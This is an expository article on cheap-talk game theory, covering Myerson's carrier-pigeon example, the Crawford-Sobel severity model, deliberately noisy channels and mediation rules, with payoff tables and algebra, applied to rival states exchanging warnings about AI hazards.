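# Neutral mediators and deliberate noise in warnings between rival states

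## Why a rival's unverifiable warning is hard to believe

Neutral mediation and deliberate noise are two ways for states that distrust each other to get a warning across. With mediation, a third party hears what one state knows and advises the other. With deliberate noise, the message goes through a channel that sometimes loses or scrambles it. Both ideas come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists developed them with expert advisers and their clients in mind, but the mathematics applies equally well to a state that discovers a danger in a technology its rival is also building. Artificial intelligence is the obvious current case. A laboratory in one country might find that its systems can fail dangerously, and its government would then have to decide what to tell the other country.

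A state in a race gains when its rival slows down, and the rival knows this. If state A warns state B to stop because of a danger, B has to consider whether the danger is real or A simply wants it to lose six months. If B cannot inspect the evidence, it has only A's word to go on. Even so, plain talk between rivals can still convey some information.

### Talk that costs nothing

State A, the sender, knows something about a hazard that its rival, State B, the receiver, does not. A sends B a warning, B chooses a response, and the outcome affects both states. Economists call a message cheap talk if it costs nothing to send, nobody can check it and it binds nobody. From here on, direct talk means cheap talk between A and B with no third party, over a line that always works. A hotline carries direct talk, and so would the planned channel between the United States and China for AI incidents.

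Cheap talk can still matter. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that a speaker has a selfish reason to tell the truth if the speaker would also suffer when the listener acts on a false belief. The philosopher David Lewis built his account of language on a case of this sort, retold in the survey *Strategic Information Transmission* (Blume, Lai and Lim 2017). The sexton of a Boston church signals to Paul Revere by hanging no lantern if the British troops are staying home, one if they are coming by land and two if they are coming by sea. The lanterns don't prove what the troops are doing, but Revere can rely on them because he and the sexton want exactly the same thing.

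In the extreme case where every gain for A is an equal loss for B, B should ignore whatever A tells it, since A would only try to change B's actions in ways that hurt B. Talk is also uninformative when the sender wants the same response whatever the facts. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a job applicant prefers the better-paid post whether or not she can do the work. She will claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

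Game theorists make these arguments precise with the concept of an equilibrium. In an equilibrium, A has a rule for which message to send given what it knows, B has a rule for how to respond to each message, and neither side could do better by changing only its own rule. B must also draw sensible conclusions from A's messages, so if A sends a certain message only when the danger is real, B must conclude from that message that the danger is real.

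There is always an equilibrium in which B learns nothing from A's messages. If B ignores everything A sends, A might as well send messages unrelated to the facts, and if A does that, B is right to ignore them. B then acts on its prior belief, meaning whatever it thought before the message came. The literature calls this babbling, or an uninformative equilibrium. The glossary of *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as an equilibrium in which the sender's behaviour does not depend on what it knows and the receiver's does not depend on what it hears.

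Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome absurd where the two sides share a language and an interest, because people start from the ordinary meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That seems right for an employer and an applicant, but two governments with a long record of propaganda against each other might well come to ignore one another even where they could do better. In a worse case, which the next example shows, the uninformative equilibrium is the *only* one.

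### A game with three responses

States A and B are both developing a technology, and A has found a fault in it. The fault may be "shared", meaning that B's systems have it too, or "local" to A. A knows which is true, but B considers each equally likely. B can halt its programme, take precautions or carry on. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B halts | B takes precautions | B carries on |
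|---|---|---|---|
| Fault is shared | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| Fault is local to A | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

The payoffs come from an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson, as presented in a blog post called *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007). The fault and the programme in this version are only letters in Myerson's. In *Noisy talk* (2007), Blume, Board and Kawamura trace the example to Myerson's 1991 textbook.

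If the fault is shared, both states prefer a halt. If it is local to A, B would like to carry on because its own systems are fine, but A would like B to take precautions anyway because a somewhat slower rival suits it. A still prefers precautions to a full halt, perhaps because a needless shutdown would reduce A's trade or raise awkward questions later. A's interests therefore partly match B's, but A always wants at least as much caution from B as B would choose with full knowledge.

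If B hears nothing, it takes precautions, which are worth 2 whether the fault is shared or local. Halting is worth 3 if the fault is shared and 0 if it is local, so it averages 1.5, and carrying on also averages 1.5. More generally, B halts only if it puts the chance of a shared fault above 2/3, and carries on only if it puts that chance below 1/3.

Now suppose A can talk and B believes it, halting if A says "shared" and carrying on if A says "local". When the fault is shared, A tells the truth and gets 2. When the fault is local, telling the truth leads B to carry on and gives A 0, while falsely saying "shared" makes B halt and gives A 1. So A says "shared" in both cases. Because B can work this out, it learns nothing from the claim.

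A subtler language would not solve this, even if A lied only sometimes or graded its warnings from "possible concern" to "emergency". In the shared case, A will send whichever message draws the most cautious response from B. A would therefore send a message that draws a weaker response only when its fault is local. B understands this and carries on when it hears such a message, so A gets 0. A could have had at least 1 by sending the alarming message, so it would never send the milder one. Every message A actually uses then leads to the same response, which must be the one B would have chosen if A had said nothing.

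B therefore always takes precautions and gets 2 every time. A gets 0 when the fault is shared and 2 when it is local, an average of 1. In the half of cases where the fault is shared, B's systems contain a real danger and both governments would prefer that B halt. B does not halt in these cases, even though A knows about the danger and warns B.

If B could see for itself whether the fault is shared or local, it would average 3 instead of 2. A would still get 2 when the fault is shared and 0 when it is local, so in this game it has no particular reason to want perfect transparency.

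### When danger comes in degrees

Real hazards vary in severity, which the standard model of cheap talk allows for. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's can still convey some information, but only in coarse ranges.

In the version economists use most, severity is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A knows *t*. B chooses a level of caution *a* on the same scale and wants it to match the severity, so B's loss is (*a* − *t*)², and a miss twice as large produces four times the loss. A wants the caution to be *t* + *b*, so its loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². A's bias, *b*, is how much more caution A wants from B than B would choose if it knew *t*. The model assumes both sides know *b*, which simplifies the problem, since a real government has to guess how much extra caution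 its rival wants from it.

Talk may still be informative here if reports are imprecise. If B only ever draws one of a few conclusions, the available exaggerations may all be too big to be worth making. Farrell and Rabin point out that the argument against talk assumes a report must have a precise meaning, so that if B marks down A's reports by some amount, A can add the same amount on top, and so on without end.

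In an example from *Lecture 4* of Wolitzky's MIT course (2024), severity can be only 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, and the bias is 3/16. Suppose B believes every report. If the true severity is 0, A wants caution of 3/16. Telling the truth produces caution of 0, which is 3/16 too low, while claiming 1/4 produces caution of 1/4, which is only 1/16 too high, so A lies. If the bias were 1/10, the truth would miss by 0.1 and the lie by 0.15, so A would tell the truth. A would be honest in that case because the next possible report is too far from the truth.

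When severity can take any value, there are no such gaps. A can always shade a report upwards by a hair, so precise honesty breaks down for any bias above zero. Coarse messages put the gaps back. Take a bias of 1/8 and suppose B recognises only two warnings:

- "Minor" covers severities from 0 to 1/4, and B responds with the midpoint, 1/8.
- "Serious" covers everything from 1/4 to 1, and B responds with 5/8.

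At a severity of exactly 1/4, A wants caution of 3/8, which is halfway between B's two possible responses, so A does not care which warning it sends. Below 1/4, A prefers "minor". At severity 0.1, for example, A wants caution of 0.225, and B's response to "minor" misses that by 0.1, while its response to "serious" misses by 0.4. Above 1/4, A prefers "serious", so it never has a reason to send the wrong warning.

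The same balancing at every boundary gives the general rule. Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, go through the algebra. Each range has to be 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *j* ranges that together fill the scale, the lowest has length 1/*j* − 2*b*(*j* − 1), and it exists only if this is above zero. So direct talk can support *j* different messages only if

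*b* < 1/(2*j*(*j* − 1)).

Two messages need a bias below 1/4, three need one below 1/12 and four need one below 1/24. Within a range of length ℓ, B's average squared miss is ℓ²/12. Weighting each range by how often severity falls in it, B's average loss comes to

1/(12*j*²) + (*j*² − 1)*b*²/3.

The first term is the loss B would have with *j* equal ranges, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal. At a bias of 1/4 or more only one range remains, which means no information at all. B then chooses caution of 1/2 whatever it hears and loses 1/12 on average. A's average loss is always B's plus *b*². *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses this model as a yardstick for the honesty of language models, gives the same pair of losses for the uninformative case. Some values, using the largest number of messages that each bias allows:

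| Bias *b* | Messages | B's average loss | A's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| 1/8 | 2 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.146 |

These are the best results direct talk can produce. Equilibria with fewer messages also exist, including the uninformative one, called babbling. Jain and Roy note that both players prefer the equilibrium with the most messages, but concede that nothing in the model rules out babbling.

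The ranges get longer towards the top of the scale. With a bias of 1/8, "minor" means severity is in the lowest quarter of the scale, while "serious" could mean anywhere in the remaining three quarters. Reassurance from a rival is informative because A would not normally want to give it. Alarm is vague, especially where B most needs to know how bad things are. The wording doesn't help much either. Blume, Lai and Lim observe that every sender in the top range might declare the maximum severity. Nearly all of them would be lying in the ordinary sense, but a receiver who understood the habit would still correctly read the message as "somewhere in the top range".

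B's distrust hurts A as well. When A's bias *b* is 1/4, its average loss under direct talk is 0.146. If A could commit in advance to reporting every severity truthfully, B would match its caution to the facts and A would lose only *b*², or 0.0625. A would choose to make that commitment before learning the severity. Once A has learned it, however, A wants to exaggerate, and B knows this.

### Which warnings fit

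Both models apply to a warning between rivals only if the two states share some interests and B cannot check the facts before it has to act.

The first condition plausibly holds for any hazard that crosses borders. An accident in B's programme could hurt A's population, so A has a stake in B's safety, but A also gains if B is delayed. The bias depends on the balance between these two interests, and nobody can determine it from a treaty or a speech. It is probably smaller for a fault that could kill people in both countries than for one that would merely embarrass B's developers.

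*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides the theory of communication by whether the sender's claims can be checked. In one tradition, which dates to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, the sender can withhold evidence but cannot lie. The other tradition includes cheap talk, where claims cannot be verified. Suppose that in the three-response game A could prove that the fault was shared whenever it was. A would always do so, because it would then want B to halt. B would halt when it saw the proof and carry on when it did not, and it would never make a mistake. The difficulty is therefore confined to warnings where proof is missing, arrives too late, or would expose secrets that A won't share. For example, the theory is useful if B must decide this week and its engineers need three months to reproduce the fault, but it is hardly needed if they can do so in an afternoon.

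A might try to back its warning with a sacrifice, such as halting its own programme first. This is less convincing than it looks, because A has the fault in its own systems whether or not B does, and so may well want to halt either way.

Promises would help a great deal if anyone could enforce them. Wolitzky lists the receiver's inability to commit in advance to a rule for responding as one feature that separates cheap talk from related models. In the three-response game, this matters more than A's dishonesty. Suppose B could bind itself to halt on "shared" and to take precautions on "local". A would then tell the truth. When the fault is shared, A prefers the halt, and when the fault is local, it gets 2 from precautions and only 1 from a halt. On average A would get 2 and B 2.5, against 1 and 2 under direct talk. But once B hears "local" and believes it, B gets 3 from carrying on and only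 2 from precautions. No court holds a state to such a promise, so A expects B to carry on, and reports a shared fault whether there is one or not.

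## How a channel that loses messages can carry more information

Myerson's remedy for the three-response game is to make the channel between the two states less reliable. Suppose A can warn B only by carrier pigeon, and half the pigeons die on the way.

The idea that an unreliable channel can help communication slightly predates the pigeon example, which comes from Myerson's textbook *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* (1991). *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2024) begins the idea's history with a 1985 example by the economist Françoise Forges. Myerson (1987), in *Incentive Constraints and Optimal Communication Systems*, then presented a game of Farrell's in which the players can communicate nothing of substance without some noise.

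### The carrier pigeon

Suppose A releases a pigeon when the fault is shared and does nothing when it is local. *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* gives this as one of the game's equilibria.

If a pigeon arrives, B knows the fault is shared and halts. If none arrives, either the fault is local and A sent no pigeon, or the fault is shared and the pigeon died. Out of 100 faults, 50 are shared and 50 are local. A releases 50 pigeons, one for each shared fault, and 25 arrive. In the other 75 cases B sees no pigeon, and in 25 of those the fault is shared, so there is a 1/3 chance that B's own systems have the fault. At that probability, taking precautions and carrying on are both worth 2 to B, so B is content to take precautions. If slightly more than half the pigeons died, B would strictly prefer to take precautions.

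When the fault is local, A gets 2 by staying silent, because B then takes precautions. If A released a pigeon anyway, it would arrive half the time, and B would then halt, leaving A with 1. The other half of the time, the pigeon would be lost and A would still get 2. A false alarm therefore gives A 1.5 on average, so A stays silent. When the fault is shared, silence gives A 0, while a pigeon gives it an even chance of 2 or 0, so A sends the pigeon.

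A's average payoff rises from 1 under direct talk to 1.5, and B's rises from 2 to 2.25. All of the gain comes from the 25 cases where B halts because of a real danger. In the other 75 cases, B takes precautions, as it would have anyway.

Over a perfect line, B would infer from silence that the fault was local. B would then carry on, which is what A lies to avoid. Over a line that loses some messages, silence is ambiguous, so B no longer punishes A for it. The lost messages partly replace the promise that B could not make, and each side gains half of what it would have gained if that promise had been enforceable.

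The loss rate matters a good deal, as the following averages from Myerson's payoffs show:

| Pigeons lost | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| 40% | 1 | 2.10 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| 60% | 1.40 | 2.20 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 2.05 |

If only 40% of pigeons die and A is honest, silence leaves B with a 2/7 chance that the fault is shared. That is below 1/3, so B carries on, and A starts to send false alarms. Some communication can still survive in an equilibrium where A sends a false alarm for one local fault in three, and B responds to silence by taking precautions half the time and otherwise carries on. B still gains a little, but A gets no more than it would from direct talk. If fewer than a third of the pigeons die, A would have to lie so often that a pigeon's arrival could not persuade B to halt, and B learns nothing.

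When the loss rate is above one half, A stays honest, but losing more warnings brings no further benefit. Anyone setting the rate without being sure of the payoffs should therefore err on the high side.

A channel that loses half of all true warnings about a dangerous fault is still a strange thing to recommend to two governments. The only argument for it is that direct talk does worse in this game, because B receives every warning but acts on none of them.

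### Random errors when danger comes in degrees

In *Noisy talk*, Blume and colleagues showed that the effect also appears in the standard model of severity and bias, so it doesn't depend on the six well-chosen payoffs.

In their version, A sends any number between 0 and 1 as its message. With a fixed probability that does not depend on the severity or on what A sent, the line replaces A's number with one drawn at random. B cannot tell whether A chose the number it receives, but both states know how often the line makes errors.

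The numbers have no inherent meaning, so A and B can settle into any code. How many numbers they assign to each range of severity makes no difference on a perfect line, but it matters on a noisy one. Suppose almost every number means "calm" and only one means "alarm". A random replacement will almost certainly be a calm number, so an alarm is almost certainly genuine, while a calm message may be an alarm that the line replaced. This works like the pigeon example, with calm messages in place of silence. Blume and colleagues point out that a line that loses messages would give the same result, as long as A sends nothing when severity is low.

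With a bias of 1/4, direct talk conveys nothing, so B always sets its caution at 1/2. If the line replaces one message in ten, there is an equilibrium in which A sends the alarm when severity is above 1/6 and a calm message when it is below. B responds to an alarm with the midpoint of the range from 1/6 to 1, which is 7/12.

B's response to a calm message takes more working out:

- A means to send a calm message one time in six, and nine in ten of these get through, which accounts for 15% of all the messages B receives. Severity averages 1/12 in these cases.
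- Random replacements account for another 10%. They tell B nothing, so severity averages 1/2.
- A calm message is therefore one that A intended with probability 0.6, and B's best response is 0.6 × 1/12 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 1/4.

At a severity of 1/6, A wants caution of 5/12. This is halfway between B's responses to a calm message (1/4) and an alarm (7/12), so A is indifferent between the two. At a severity of 0.1, A wants 0.35. A calm message misses that by 0.1 and an alarm by 0.23, so A sends the calm one. If the line were perfect and B believed the same two messages, a calm message would produce caution of only 1/12. That would miss by 0.27, more than the alarm would, so A would raise the alarm. The noise raises B's response to a calm message toward the level A wants, so A no longer has a reason to exaggerate a minor hazard.

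B's average loss falls from 1/12 to 1/16. A's loss falls too, from 0.146 to 0.125. The formulas in *Noisy talk* give these results for other error rates at the same bias:

| Messages replaced | A sends the alarm above | B's caution after "calm" | B's caution after "alarm" | B's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no usable threshold | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.083 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.070 |
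| 10% | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.072 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.081 |

A noise rate of 10% is best for this bias, but even a line that scrambles nine messages in ten is slightly better than a perfect one. B's loss also depends on how the code divides the numbers between "calm" and "alarm". If each had half, B's loss at 10% noise would be about 0.065. If "alarm" had almost all of them, so that errors looked like alarms, the loss would return to 0.083.

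### The general result and its limits

The main theorem is that, for nearly every bias below 1/2, any small enough positive amount of noise permits an equilibrium that both states prefer to every equilibrium of direct talk. The exceptions are biases of 1/8, 1/18, 1/32 and so on, or 1/(2*N*²) for whole numbers *N* above 1. At these values the best direct talk is already as good as any scheme of this kind can be. For biases from 1/4 up to 1/2, where direct talk conveys nothing, every positive noise level short of total scrambling permits an improvement.

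At the best error rate, B's average loss is *b*(1 − *b*)/3, which is also the lowest loss B could reach with a neutral mediator.

The gains are much smaller where direct talk already works. Blume and colleagues give the example of a bias of 1/10. On a perfect line, the best equilibrium has two messages, divided at a severity of 0.3, and B loses 0.0308. If the line garbles one message in 126, three ranges become possible, divided at 0.04 and 0.32, and B loses 0.0300, about 3% less. The finer ranges alone would have cut B's loss to 0.0280, but the errors destroy some information, which raises it to 0.0285, and B's inability to recognise the errors raises it again to 0.0300.

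It is also easy to add too much noise. By the same formulas, this three-range equilibrium becomes worse than the best direct talk once the line garbles more than about 2.5% of messages. Other equilibria might do better at that point, but Blume and colleagues say they do not know the best one for an arbitrary bias and error rate. Two governments that know each other's bias only roughly could hardly set an error rate to within a percentage point or two. Deliberate noise looks more useful where the conflict is so serious that direct talk conveys nothing, since almost any amount then helps.

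The requirement is a little less demanding because the error rate can differ between messages. If it varies smoothly from one message to another, A can reserve the more reliable messages for alarms and use the others to signal calm. A good equilibrium then exists as long as some messages have a low enough error rate, even if nearly all the rest are very unreliable.

Noise helps only through its effect on A's incentives. If the two states want the same thing, noise only makes communication worse, which is the starting point of *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012). In the severity model with a bias of zero, replacing 10% of messages raises B's loss from zero to a tenth of 1/12. More noise also hurts a sender that can commit in advance to a rule for what it will disclose, at least for one common type of channel, according to the survey of earlier work in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding,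 or Misinformation* (2026).

No information gets across once the bias reaches 1/2, however noisy the line is. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (2026) describes the 2007 result as noise softening a conflict of interest, and points out that this mechanism is absent when one side wants approval whatever the facts. A state that wants its rival to halt in every case is in that position, so no loss rate will make it stay silent about a local fault.

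### What does not count as noise

In these results, "noise" means a known chance, outside A's control, that a message goes missing or changes at random. Sobel and Crawford used the word differently when they wrote that a sender introduces noise by reporting only a range. That sender is choosing to be vague and will be precise whenever precision serves its interests better.

A cannot get the same result by imitating the pigeons over a perfect line. It could announce that it will toss a coin each time it finds a shared fault and send a warning only on heads. If B believed this, both states would get the same payoffs as with the pigeons. But when the coin lands tails, A gets 0 if it keeps quiet and 2 if it sends the warning anyway. B cannot see the coin and knows that A would send the warning either way, so silence tells B that the fault is local, and the arrangement fails. In *Mediated Talk*,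 Blume and colleagues describe another game in which both sides would gain if the sender told the truth two times in three, but the sender would never choose to keep to that proportion.

A noisy line may deliver a calm message when A has sent an alarm, but this is not lying either. A lie works by moving B's belief in the direction A wants, whereas the line's errors occur just as often whatever A wants, and B has already allowed for them. In the example with 10% noise, B responds to a calm message with caution of 1/4, which is exactly the average severity behind calm messages. B is sometimes wrong but makes no systematic error that A could exploit. In *Noisy talk*, Blume and colleagues go further and say that the notion of deception has no content in their model, because messages mean only what the sender's behaviour makes them mean.

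Message loss doesn't help if neither government knows about it. If half of A's messages vanish but both governments think the line is perfect, they will behave as they do in direct talk. Partial knowledge is not enough either. If B thinks the line loses a quarter of its messages when it really loses half, B will hear nothing, put the chance that the fault is shared at 1/5, and carry on. A, expecting this, sends false alarms. So B must be right about the loss rate, and A must know that B is. *Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) considers parties who are unsure of the error rate and guard against the worst possibility. That uncertainty hinders efficient communication even when the parties have a common interest.

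### Why not send the warning again?

A serious objection is that people who know a line is bad repeat themselves, and A has every reason to do so when the fault is shared. If it releases two pigeons, the chance that both die is 1/4, and with three it is 1/8. B knows that A would do this, so if it expects three pigeons and sees none, it puts the chance of a shared fault at only 1/9 and carries on. To avoid that response, A then has to send false alarms about local faults, which returns both states to their original position. Engineers also generally use repetition to overcome noise. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017) draws on the standard result that a long enough sequence of signals lets a receiver recover almost every message correctly. A wouldn't need B to confirm receipt, because it could see that B's programme had not halted and try again.

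An ordinary telephone causes just as much trouble. Suppose no pigeon has arrived and A calls to say, "We did send one." If B believes this and halts, A gets 2 instead of 0 when the fault is shared, but 1 instead of the 2 it already gets from B's precautions when the fault is local. Only a state with a shared fault would want B to believe the claim, which seems a good reason for B to believe it. The glossary of *Signaling Games* calls a group of senders self-signalling if all its members, and no other senders, would gain from the response B would make if it knew they belonged to the group. An equilibrium is "neologism-proof" if no group can make such a claim, and the pigeon equilibrium fails this test if the telephone works.

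But the claim is credible only as long as B does not expect it. Once B expects a call after every lost pigeon, B takes silence to mean that the fault is local and carries on, so A calls whether the fault is shared or local. The uninformative equilibrium of direct talk fails the same test, since a plain warning there would also appeal only to a state with a shared fault. The test alone therefore cannot determine how the two governments should behave when every line is open.

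B could ignore the telephone and act only on messages sent by pigeon. This is an equilibrium, because A gains nothing by talking on a line that B ignores. But a government would probably struggle to keep to this policy when a rival was on the telephone insisting that a warning about a lethal fault had been lost.

A firmer reply puts three conditions on the channel. First, a single random draw must decide whether B hears about a given hazard, so that repeated warnings about it either all get through or all get lost. Second, B must decide before A can reach it by another route. Third, whoever runs the channel must leave the noise on even when a warning looks genuine. A hotline between two capitals meets none of these conditions, though a single carrier pigeon comes closer because A cannot repeat the warning.

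The same difficulty appears in research on misunderstanding. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, studies two people playing Chicken, a game in which each wants to press ahead while the other gives way. If they understand each other perfectly and talk in the open, the highest equal payoff they can reach is 3.5 each. If each has a one-in-three chance of not understanding the other's vocabulary, they can reach 3.6. Neither player has private knowledge of a hazard, so the result is about coordinating moves, not about warnings. Blume also openly assumes that nobody's understanding improves during the conversation, whereas real negotiators ask what a word means.

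Repetition cannot remove the ambiguity if it comes from B's doubt about whether A has found anything, because a state that has not studied a fault has no lost message to send again. *Noisy talk* describes a 1994 model by David Austen-Smith in which the receiver cannot tell whether the sender knows the facts. Silence may then mean that the sender has nothing to report, and this makes communication possible at some levels of bias where it would otherwise fail. But Austen-Smith assumes that an uninformed sender cannot send a message at all. This assumption matters in the three-response game. If A had not looked into the fault, a halt by B would be worth 1.5 to A on average and precautions only 1, so A would want to raise the alarm anyway. B would therefore need some evidence that A had investigated.

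## What a mediator can do that the parties cannot

A mediator who hears A's report can blur it or treat different kinds of report differently, while a carrier pigeon can only lose it. In the three-response game, the best mediation gives B an average of 2.5, compared with 2.25 from pigeons and 2 from direct talk. No other form of communication can give B a higher average in that game, as long as nobody can check A's claims and B stays free to choose its response.

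### What counts as a mediator

A mediator in game theory has a narrower job than a diplomatic mediator. State A privately tells the mediator what it knows about the hazard. The mediator then chooses a recommendation for state B, using a rule that both states have known from the start. The rule may involve chance, so the same report might lead to one recommendation with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. B hears the recommendation but not A's report, and can ignore the advice.

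The mediator knows nothing about the hazard except what A says. An inspector goes into A's laboratory and finds out whether the fault is real, so B no longer depends on A's word. A messenger repeats A's words exactly, so B gets the same message it would get over a hotline. An arbitrator hears A's report just as a mediator does, but its decision binds B. In *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009) assume that courts will enforce an arbitrator's decision against a party that resists it, but rival states can seldom count on such enforcement.

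B can benefit from the advice of a mediator who knows only what A has said, because the mediator's rule changes what A can gain by lying. Blume and colleagues show this for their game in which the sender would not keep to telling the truth two times in three. A mediator introduces the errors instead, by passing the sender's message on with probability 1/3 and otherwise picking one of the two possible messages at random. A truthful message then reaches the receiver correctly two times in three. The sender gets 5 when it does and 3 when it does not, so it wants to tell the truth every time. Its average payoff is 4.33, compared with 2 if nobody talks, and the receiver's rises from 7 to 7.33.

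### Honesty and obedience

A mediator's rule works only if A wants to report truthfully and B wants to follow the advice. Let *t* be what A knows and *r* a response by B. The rule consists of the probabilities *m*(*r* | *t*) that the mediator recommends *r* when A reports *t*. Let *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ be the payoffs of A and B, and π(*t*) B's prior probability for *t*.

Honesty requires that, for every true *t* and every false report *t*′,

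Σᵣ *m*(*r* | *t*) *u*ₐ(*r*, *t*) ≥ Σᵣ *m*(*r* | *t*′) *u*ₐ(*r*, *t*).

The left side is what A expects if it tells the truth, and the right side is what it expects if it claims *t*′ instead.

Obedience requires that, for every recommendation *r* and every other response *r*′,

Σₜ π(*t*) *m*(*r* | *t*) *u*ᵦ(*r*, *t*) ≥ Σₜ π(*t*) *m*(*r* | *t*) *u*ᵦ(*r*′, *t*).

After the mediator recommends *r*, B works out how likely each *t* is given that recommendation. Following it must then be at least as good for B as any other action.

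A rule that meets both sets of conditions is a communication equilibrium. Myerson laid the groundwork in a 1982 article, and Forges (1986), in *An Approach to Communication Equilibria*, extended the ordinary concept of equilibrium, step by step, to games whose players can communicate before or even during play. The two sets of conditions are enough here because A only reports and B only acts. If both states held secrets and had to act, one of them might lie and then disobey, and the conditions would have to rule out that combination too.

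The conditions are all linear in the probabilities *m*(*r* | *t*), so, as Myerson points out, finding the best rule is a linear programming problem, a standard type that computers solve easily.

The search can stop at rules of this simple form because of the revelation principle. A and B might communicate in any way, with any number of rounds, go-betweens and faulty lines. For any equilibrium of that exchange, a mediator could ask A what it knows, simulate the exchange as the two states would have conducted it, and tell B only what B would have done at the end. If A could gain by lying to this mediator, it could have gained in the original exchange by acting as if it knew something else. If B could gain by disobeying, it could also have gained in the original exchange, where it had at least as much information. Neither state could gain by deviating from the original equilibrium, so the simulated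 version is also an equilibrium, and it leads to the same responses with the same probabilities. The best mediator therefore does at least as well as any hotline or summit.

The principle only says that a good equilibrium exists, though. The uninformative equilibrium survives with a mediator in place.

### B's best mediator in the three-response game

The rule that gives B the highest average payoff is this:

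| A's report | Halt | Take precautions | Carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shared" | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| "Local" | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Out of 60 faults, 30 are shared and 30 are local. If A is honest, the mediator advises a halt for 20 of the shared faults and precautions for the other 10. It advises precautions for 20 of the local faults and tells B to carry on for the other 10. Each condition can be checked from the payoffs:

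- When the fault is shared, an honest report gives A a 2/3 chance of a halt, which is worth 2, and otherwise precautions, which are worth 0. A averages 4/3. If it reported "local", it would average −1/3.
- When the fault is local, honesty gives A a 2/3 chance of precautions, worth 2, and so averages 4/3. A false report of "shared" would give it 1 from a halt two times in three and 2 from precautions one time in three, which is also 4/3. A gains nothing by lying.
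- Advice to halt comes only after a report of "shared". B is then sure that its systems have the fault, and halting gives it 3 instead of 2.
- Of the 30 cases where the mediator advises precautions, 10 are shared faults, so B puts the chance of a shared fault at 1/3. Precautions and carrying on are both worth 2 at that point, while halting is worth only 1.
- Advice to carry on comes only after a report of "local", and carrying on then gives B its best payoff of 3.

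A averages 4/3 and B averages 2.5. B halts for two-thirds of the real dangers, compared with half when they used the pigeons. It also correctly carries on for a third of the harmless faults, which never happened with the pigeons. A no longer lies to stop B from carrying on, because a false report of "shared" has a 2/3 chance of causing a needless halt.

Some algebra shows why the mediator cannot do more. Let *x* be the chance that it advises a halt after "shared" and *y* the chance that it advises precautions after "local". It advises precautions after the remaining "shared" reports and carrying on after the remaining "local" ones. B's average payoff is then (5 + *x* − *y*)/2, so B wants *x* high and *y* low. A will report a local fault honestly only if *y* is at least 1 − *x*/2, and otherwise falls back on false alarms. B will follow the advice only if *y* is at most 2(1 − *x*), because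 above that it treats advice to take precautions as a sign that it can safely carry on. Both limits can hold only if *x* is no more than 2/3, and at that value *y* must also be 2/3. Letting the mediator sometimes advise a halt after "local", or carrying on after "shared", does not raise B's maximum payoff.

| Arrangement | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Direct talk | 1 | 2 |
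| Channel that loses half of all warnings | 1.50 | 2.25 |
| B's best mediator | 1.33 | 2.50 |
| B sees the facts for itself | 1 | 3 |

A does better with the pigeons than with B's favourite mediator, and the 1.5 it gets from them is the most that any mediator can give it in this game. The pigeons are equivalent to a mediator who advises a halt for half of the "shared" reports and precautions in every other case. Both states would prefer either arrangement to direct talk, but they would disagree about which to adopt, so even a perfectly neutral mediator would need a rule settled by bargaining.

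The rule in the first table leaves no room for error, since A is indifferent when its fault is local and B is indifferent when it hears "take precautions". A slightly different rule gives both states a positive reason to comply. The mediator advises a halt after 60% of "shared" reports and precautions after 75% of "local" ones. When the fault is local, A gets 1.5 by reporting honestly and 1.4 by lying. When B hears "take precautions", it puts the chance of a shared fault at about 0.35, just high enough for it to prefer precautions to carrying on. B's average payoff falls from 2.5 to about 2.43, a small loss to accept if the two governments know each other's payoffs only approximately.

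A mediator also handles repeated warnings from A better than a pigeon does. It can record each hazard A reports and refuse to make another random draw for the same one. But it cannot stop A from telephoning B to say what A reported, so a second, open line is still a problem.

### Mediation when danger comes in degrees

In the severity model, Goltsman and colleagues proved that no mediator can do better than the best noisy line. For biases up to 1/2, B's average loss is then

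*b*(1 − *b*)/3.

Above 1/2, no mediator can help. The direct-talk column in the next table gives B's loss when A sends a single message and both sides play their best equilibrium. The last column gives B's loss under an arbitrator whose decision binds B.

| Bias *b* | Direct talk | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 1/8 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0130 |
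| 1/5 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
| 1/4 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 2/5 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |

At a bias of 1/4, the three losses are exactly 1/12, 1/16 and 1/24.

The proof behind the formula gives a simple test for whether a mediator's rule is the best possible. B follows the advice only if each recommended level of caution equals the average severity behind it. A is honest only if its payoff varies with severity in a particular way, so its payoff at severity zero determines the rest. Goltsman and colleagues combine these two conditions to show that B's average loss equals *b*(1 − *b*)/3 plus one-third of A's loss when severity is zero. A's loss cannot be negative, so B's average loss is at least *b*(1 − *b*)/3. It equals this minimum when A, facing a hazard of severity zero, is certain to get the caution it wants, which is *b*.

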